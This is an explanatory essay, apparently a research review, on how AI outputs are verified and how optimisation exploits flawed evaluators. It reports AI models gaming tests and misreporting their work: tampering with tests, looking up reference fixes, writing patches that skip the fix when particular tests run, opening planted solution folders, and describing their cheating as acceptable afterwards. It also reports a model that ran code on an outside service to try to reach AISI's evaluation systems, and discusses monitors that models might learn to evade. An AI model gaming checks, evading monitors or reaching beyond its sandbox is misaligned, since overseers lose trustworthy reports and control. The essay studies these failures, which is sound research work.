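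Henry Cohn, a mathematician, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people without understanding can't work out what they need to ask. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

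OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism. It calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. A trained mathematician can at least study a proof, which gives these groups a better starting point than Flint's astronomers, who couldn't work out a law of gravity from a network's weights. But no program can score how well people understand a proof, so a search that rewards correct proofs doesn't directly favour enlightening ones.

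### Physics calculations and faulty answer keys

Most scientific work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so people often check a calculation against a known answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI this way on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

Chandra and colleagues had to do some work to make the answers checkable. One problem asks how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The natural answer is a formula, but it can be written in many equivalent ways. They therefore supplied a value for each physical quantity and asked for a number, which is easy to compare with the expected one. Using a language model to judge whether two formulas matched would have added mistakes.

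OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and Astra's answers were right in each case.

The same thing has happened on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-examine six widely used physics benchmarks. On the three that drew their questions from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only four. In the rest, the question or its answer key was faulty, or the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader rejected a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had $\sqrt6P/18$,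 which is the same quantity. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, the model scored 32.3% under the original grading and 87.5% on the 54 problems the physicists kept after review.

These corrections may slightly overstate how well the models did. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions where the grader had marked every one of the model's attempts wrong, so they wouldn't have found wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

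An answer key makes checking trivial, but someone has to solve the problem to write it. If the model is better at these calculations than the expert who wrote the key, a mismatch may be a reason to suspect the key. Comparing the two answers is still useful, because it shows the expert which problems to recheck. It could miss an error that the expert and the model share. Two independent calculations are unlikely to give the same wrong number to several digits, but some experts who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the calculations may not always have been independent.

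A wrong answer in the key usually does limited damage in training. If no attempt reproduces the wrong number, every attempt scores zero, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from that question. Accepting wrong answers does more damage, because training makes those answers more likely.

Chandra and colleagues also note that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and get absorbed in details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues have no measurements of this and acknowledge that others' experience may differ. It would be difficult to measure, because there is no reference answer for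 whether a question was worth asking.

### Why software is harder to check

Wei used the software behind Instagram as an example of work that is easy to check. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the team that builds Alibaba's language models, argues that for coding agents, producing a complex candidate solution is no longer difficult and reliably verifying it has become the harder problem.

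It gives two reasons. People can't fully say what they want, and often discover a requirement only when they see a program that violates it. Training then makes the gap between the check and the intention wider, because the model learns to exploit it. The team judges a verifier by three properties:

- *Scalability*: whether it is cheap enough to use on the scale that training needs.
- *Faithfulness*: how much of the user's real intention it captures.
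- *Robustness*: whether its judgements stay faithful across varied inputs and as the model it scores gets stronger.

The usual methods each lack one of them.

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No, they cover only a small part of the intention | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

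The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. We can still prove that particular programs are correct, as in the sorting example. Unstated intentions are a more serious problem in practice, because a proof can cover only the requirements that someone has written down.

### Four verifiers for coding agents

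The Qwen team tried four kinds of verifier, each for a different kind of work.

**Tests.** To create tasks about repairing software, the team took real changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each change included a repair and some tests. A valid set of tests had to fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. Some tests that met this condition still checked something unrelated to the instructions, or required the program to reproduce a typing error. The team therefore built a *quality judge*, an AI agent that explores the code and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Removing the tasks it rejected improved training results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

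Good tests can't show how a model arrived at its solution. Some models looked up the original repair online or tampered with the tests. In one sample of attempts, 4.32% retrieved material containing the solution, and these passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team added a *behaviour monitor* that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network use, and penalises suspicious steps. During training, another AI agent reviews recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

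The following averages cover three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software faults.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the monitor flagged it ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. In the introduction, the team credits the improvement to the quality judge and the monitor together, but these figures come from a comparison that added only the monitor. The same monitor also determined what counted as hacked, both in training and in the final measurement. As with the lie detectors that Cundy and Gleave studied, the model may have stopped cheating in some cases and learned to avoid detection in others, and any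 cheating the monitor missed would count as clean. The result is good evidence that the monitor suppressed the tricks it could detect.

**A judge that uses the program.** Tests can't easily show whether a web page looks good or its menus work. The team gave a language model screenshots of each page, its source code and a checklist averaging about 26 items. This judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. When the team used static judges like this one in training, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. An *interactive judge* avoided this problem by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms in a real browser, then judging the recording. Using it to select training examples raised an intermediate model's score with human evaluators from 78 to 84.

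The user who asked for the work knows best what they wanted. The team collected 125,528 work sessions between engineers and a coding assistant, then had a language model label each engineer's reply. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive, because satisfied people usually move on to the next request. Training that discouraged the behaviour engineers had complained about achieved a 28.1% success rate on one internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. These replies closely reflect what users want, but users can complain only about faults they notice.

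**An agent that inspects a whole project.** When a model writes a complete program from a description, the possible faults depend on how it chose to build the program, so nobody can write all the tests in advance. Researchers had an agent turn the description into a checklist and test the finished code against it. They compared its scores with those from existing test suites on up to four candidate programs for each of 104 tasks. At first the agent often read the code without running it. A version that ran tests picked the best candidate 57.9% of the time, but it mostly tested single functions and could give high scores to programs that didn't work as a whole. The next version sometimes fixed bugs before scoring the program, or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the figure to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

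The Qwen team concludes that no fixed verifier can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding verifiers. The team's experiments support rebuilding, since updating and combining verifiers helped, but they don't show that every fixed verifier must eventually fail. The team also didn't directly compare the effort of checking a program with the effort of writing it.

### When a model judges the repairs

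In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often coding tests accept bad work and whether AI can fix the tests. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan asked a language model to write patches (code changes) that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference solution and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input.

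With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the average was 57.8%. One patch skipped the fix only when it detected that either of two particular test functions was running. Some of the other patches' differences from the reference may be harmless, because two good solutions can treat an unusual input differently. But for 21.8% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found patches that differed from the reference on an input described in the task itself.

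Rajan had AI try to write better tests, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference solution. Rajan also asked an AI judge whether each new test would block a particular bad patch. The judge said yes in 61 cases that could be checked by running the tests, and it was wrong in 30 of them. Even among tests that accepted the reference solution, it was wrong on 16 of 42. It reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

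Running the code was much more reliable than asking for an opinion. A useful test has to accept the reference solution and reject the bad patch, and a computer can check both. Rajan applied this rule to bad patches from the training data of an open coding agent and got working tests for 290 of 324. So checking can still be easy in software if a correct solution is available for comparison, but someone asking for a new program doesn't have one.

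The tests were also right more often than one might expect from the attacks. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for the same agent. On a case described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, but an AI reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong. Other AI reviews judged as many as 10.5% to be wrong, and no person labelled the patches. Deliberate attacks show what a model could do and still pass the tests, which can be much worse than what an ordinary model does.

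### What a revert rate misses

Evidence from a company where AI wrote most of the code looks more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a firm that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer roughly doubled, but the share later reverted, or undone, didn't rise. By one of the study's estimates, pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, while pull requests that reverted earlier work rose to only 1.4 times.

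If much of the new code had been obviously broken, developers would probably have reverted more of it. But the revert rate misses faults that nobody has noticed and faults that developers fix with another change. It is also weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain, which was one of the hidden downsides in Christiano's example of a company run entirely by A/B tests.

People were also reviewing less closely. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated review replaced some human review. He and colleagues warn that a steady acceptance rate reveals little about quality when the standard for acceptance may have changed. The same applies to reverts,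 since people who look less closely may find fewer faults.

This wasn't limited to one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of those with traceable AI involvement, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from their level in early 2024, when coding agents were not yet common. Some of that drop may be because the code needed fewer comments, but a revert rate can't show whether the code improved or reviewers became more lenient.

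### Which tasks keep the advantage

Checking stays much easier than producing when people can write down everything they need from a solution in a form that a computer can test. The local smoothing conjecture, for example, has a short statement, and a harder proof would mean more checking for the kernel but no more work for the person reading the statement. Similarly, a programmer who wants a faster version of an existing routine can test it against the old routine's answers.

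Checking also keeps much of its advantage in scientific calculations, if someone can produce a reliable answer or trace a disagreement to its source. In Rajan's audit, an AI agent tried to cheat on 61 scientific computing tasks and failed on all of them. Ordinary software tasks were more vulnerable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on its 731 tasks and repaired or retired 480 of them, but one round of attacks on the revised version still found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100.

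Most software has to satisfy requirements that nobody has written down, including the project's conventions and the needs of whoever changes the code next. A specification that covered all of them might be as long as the program and as hard to get right.

Whether checking has become harder than producing also depends on who is producing. An experienced engineer may still review a change faster than a colleague could write it. But AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing code, while careful human reading takes about as much effort as before. The Qwen team's claim is most convincing as a comparison between an AI that writes and a person who has to check. That person can accept less code than the AI can write, read it less carefully, or use AI assistance such as debate, which is useful only if its judge can test the helpers' claims.

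## What a stronger search does to an imperfect evaluation

Every evaluator has flaws. Tests miss requirements, judges respond to style, and answer keys contain mistakes. A slightly wrong score can evidently still be a good guide, since researchers reused the ImageNet test set for years with little harm, but they were choosing among fairly similar networks. People disagree about whether a small flaw stays small when a search can try far more candidates, or far stranger ones. The worry that it won't is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

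### Value plus error

Suppose the evaluator gives each candidate a score

$$S = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the candidate's real value and $X$ is the evaluator's error. The search can use only $S$. How much value does it get by choosing a high score?

The answer is reassuring if $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve. Once we know that the score is $s$, nothing distinguishes the two parts, so they have the same expected size. They also add up to $s$, so

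$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

On average, half of a high score is error, but candidates with higher scores are still better on average. The best score among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6, so the winner's expected value is about 2.3. With a perfect evaluation, it would be about 3.2. The expected value is a fraction $\text{Var}(V)/(\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X))$ of the score. This fraction is smaller when the error has a larger variance than the value, but searching harder still helps.

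This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For example, a judge might usually be about right but occasionally give an absurdly high mark. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. The value is normal in both cases.

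| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, about 1 candidate in 940 has an error above 10, but only about 1 in $10^{23}$ has a value above 10. A candidate that scores 10 is therefore almost always an ordinary one with a huge error. Beyond a score of 3 or 4, candidates with higher scores are worse on average.

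Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of what the search finds falls back to the average of all candidates as the search demands ever higher scores. That average is what picking at random would give.

### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

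The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to limit this damage. Developers generally measure the drift with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the new model's, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model favours responses that the old one rarely gave.

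Kwa and colleagues show that penalizing divergence from the starting model can fail when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless response once in a million tries, and the evaluator scores that response at 10,000. If training raises the rate to once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.006. By comparison, picking the better of two responses produces a divergence of 0.19. A model can therefore reach a very high average score while staying close to its starting point and becoming no more useful.

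They also prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors that are independent of value. If value has no upper limit, developers can get as much of it as they like by loosening the penalty.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that those models weren't vulnerable to the extreme failure, although nobody can search every possible text. Other evaluators may be vulnerable. For example, the natural score for a trading system is its profit, and financial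 returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the error depends on the candidate's value. In one example, the evaluator scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but makes normally distributed errors about candidates whose value is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of value. The highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, so the average value of the candidates above any cut-off stays below 1, however high the cut-off.

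### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of a stronger search with language models. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then searched for responses that a proxy scored highly, and used the gold model to check whether those responses were really better.

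One of their searches was best-of-n sampling. Its divergence from the starting model has a simple formula,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which grows slowly, because drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed

$$R(d) = d(a - bd).$$

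The constant $a$ sets how quickly the reward rises at the start, and $b$ sets how quickly losses offset that rise. Both depend on the proxy.

For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, then $R(d) = d - 0.2d^2$. Its slope is $1-0.4d$, so the reward peaks at $d=2.5$. The divergence there is 6.25, so $\log n \approx 7.25$ and $n\approx 1{,}400$. The reward returns to zero at $d=5$.

| Samples | $d$ | True reward |
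|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. With these constants, someone who drew 60,000 samples would waste a lot of computing power but still get a much better response than the starting model usually gives. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples.

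Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$. It needed much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the model and to over-optimise it, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning can still move a long way from the original model, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

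Policies reached higher gold rewards when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. The experimenters also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although they had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

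Independent normal errors can't explain why the gold reward eventually fell, because under that model more selection always helps. The experimenters mainly attribute the fall to the search reaching responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may reward length even when an answer is already far too long. Kwa and colleagues also think error and value must be related, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

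The experiment left out one problem, the gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want. Its policies were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The rise and fall has appeared in several other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model, so eliminating that model doesn't solve the problem.

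*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. In a medical experiment, the score used in training and a separate gold score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Both gold scores were measured on material unlike the training questions, where the damage was largest.

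The true reward doesn't always follow this curve. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others in which it may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that the 2022 experiment had left open: how much optimisation can a given amount of preference data support? They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the permitted divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, then the average gain in true reward is at most

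$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit, $K$, means that a model can't improve much while staying close to its starting point. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The most anyone could do with the comparisons is choose the best of those relevant responses, and the best of $m$ normal rewards is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. If $K$ is larger than $\log(1+2pM)$, more divergence can't raise the second limit and may lead the model to exploit the proxy's errors.

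This limit is severe because it depends on the logarithm of the number of relevant responses. Doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The experiments fit the formula well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the main test of the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. That difference was too small to distinguish the two from that test alone, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The researchers tested best-of-n and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, but have not yet tested human preferences or actual policy training.

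Although small flaws therefore grow under optimisation, developers can often predict how far to optimise. But they need a trustworthy score to find the peak. In these experiments, that score came from the gold model. With real preferences, developers would need fresh human judgements, which are useful only for work that people can judge.

### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

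$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, a change that improves the proxy score never lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if policies may choose their actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans.

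1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy must then be best on both, and some policy must be worst on both. Otherwise the rewards would disagree about a pair of policies.
2. Mix these two, following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst with probability $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the expected reward rises in a straight line on both measures.
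3. Take any other policy. It ties with the mixture at $\lambda=\alpha$ on the proxy and at $\lambda=\beta$ on the true reward.
4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, choose a $\lambda$ halfway between them. That mixture beats the policy on one measure and loses on the other, so the rewards are hackable after all.
5. Therefore $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

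The same conclusion holds for policies that choose randomly at each step, and even if we consider only policies close to the best on the proxy. It doesn't hold for every restricted set of policies. Any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has a useful proxy that is unhackable but not identical to the true reward.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that cleans a house. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, the proxy and the owner never rank two policies in opposite orders. If the robot can act randomly, they sometimes do, which makes the pair hackable. For example, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both measures, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten scores 0.9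 on the proxy but 1.9 for the owner.

But this proxy would do the owner little harm. A robot that maximises it will clean the attic and bedroom every day, which gives the owner at least 2 of the 3 available points. The theorem requires only one disagreement, however small the loss, and applies whether or not a search would ever find it. It also counts cases where the proxy gives no credit for something good. A dishwashing robot might in principle solve climate change without raising its score, but its failure to discover how is hardly a fault in the training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

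In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes, and assume that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless, as they would be if most ways of rearranging the world left nobody alive. An agent that acts at random can't bring about such outcomes, but an extremely capable agent can, and will if its objective happens to favour one. Under these conditions, the designer could avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences or by limiting the agent's abilities. They show that the right limit would also produce valuable results, much like stopping near the top of the curve.

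This is a clear account of how greater ability could make a harmless flaw disastrous. It depends on an agent that knows how its environment works, finds the policy with the highest expected score and keeps the same objective. No current system does all three, and developers who notice a problem can change the objective.

### How often frontier models cheat

Evaluators have measured how often advanced models exploit flaws in practice. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its report in June. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete half the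 time.

METR counts it as cheating if a model raises its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

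| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of what the model could do. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

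The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system, within set rules. Another language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). AISI checked this monitor against cases that people had identified, but it may still have missed some cheating, so the reported rates are lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for 475 attempts by each model.

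| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

All five models cheated without being prompted to. These figures count attempts to cheat, and AISI reviews its published results by hand to keep successful cheating from inflating them. When AISI asked the models about their actions afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so asking a model or reading its reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect it.

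Both studies had to decide which actions counted as cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided most of this problem by planting a shortcut. They took 89 programming tasks and added a folder to each that contained the solution and the tests, along with a note not to explore it. Software recorded each time an agent opened these files. They tested five models under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 attempts in total. The table gives the share of completed attempts in which the model used the folder.

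| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

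Roth and colleagues regard the second column of results as the most realistic, because developers can always ask a model not to cheat but can't warn it about flaws they don't know exist. With this general warning, four of the models cheated about half as often. More specific warnings worked much better. But Gemini cheated more when told to avoid unintended solutions.

The log proves that an agent opened a file, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The log also records only shortcuts that the experimenters planted.

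Cheating rates vary widely with the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, and on at most 2% in the other. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted folders but the least on the contradictory tests. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore not very meaningful.

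### Does ability raise or lower hacking?

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which both completed more than 85% of the tasks, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, the related model DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that R1-Zero's training on checkable answers made cheating more common, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

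Another study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), found that stronger models did better on hidden tests. It gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system's core. The agents could see tests of individual features, while the hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly all the agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but agents using weaker models failed many more of the hidden ones.

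The gap also grew with the size of the project. In the worst tenth of attempts, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more steps to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. This fits the idea that a longer search can exploit a weak test instead of improving the work.

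Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. A weak model may try to build a working database and get the connections between its features wrong. Other cases were clearly exploits, including a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs. Stronger models could have smaller gaps because they program better, even if they are just as prone to exploit the tests.

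It helps to separate finding a flaw from choosing to use it:

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(\text{find a flaw}) \times P(\text{use it} \mid \text{found}).$$

A stronger model can cheat less than a weaker one, even if it finds more flaws to exploit, when it uses a smaller share of them. For example, a weak model that finds a flaw in 20% of tasks and uses half of the flaws it finds will cheat on 10% of tasks. A stronger model that finds a flaw in 60% of tasks but uses only 5% of them will cheat on 3%.

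The studies measure different parts of this product. In Rajan's audit of coding tests, the stronger attacker succeeded on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. Both were trying to cheat, so the difference is evidence that ability helps with finding flaws. Roth and colleagues planted a shortcut, which made it easy to find, so their results mostly reflect how willing a model is to use one. Willingness depended heavily on the instructions and on the model's developer. AISI's rates combine ability and willingness, which may be why they show no trend.

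Task difficulty can also affect each part differently. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduced planted shortcuts, found that most models cheated more as its games became harder, and Roth and colleagues found the same for programming tasks. A model has more to gain from an easy shortcut when the honest route is difficult. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less cheating on harder programming problems, and suggests that cheating was also harder to carry out on those problems.

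The two probabilities are separate for a finished model, but training can link them. Reinforcement learning can reward the use of a flaw only if the model happens to find it. A more capable model may find the flaw during training, get a high score and become more likely to use similar flaws later. Training a stronger model against the same weak evaluator could therefore make it more likely to try to cheat, as well as better at it. Gao and colleagues didn't see this in the policies they compared, but those policies weren't capable of deliberate exploits.

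Even a constant rate of cheating could become more dangerous as models become more capable, because they can do more damage each time. During AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made one task impossible. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

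## What high-scoring models learn, and whether correcting the evaluation helps

When developers catch a model cheating, they usually repair the evaluator or penalise the behaviour, then continue training. Whether this works depends on what the model has learned. If it has learned a single trick, it may drop the trick once it no longer raises its score. If it has learned to aim at a high score, it will look for whatever scores well under the repaired evaluator, which could be honest work or a trick nobody has noticed.

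### Turner's two children

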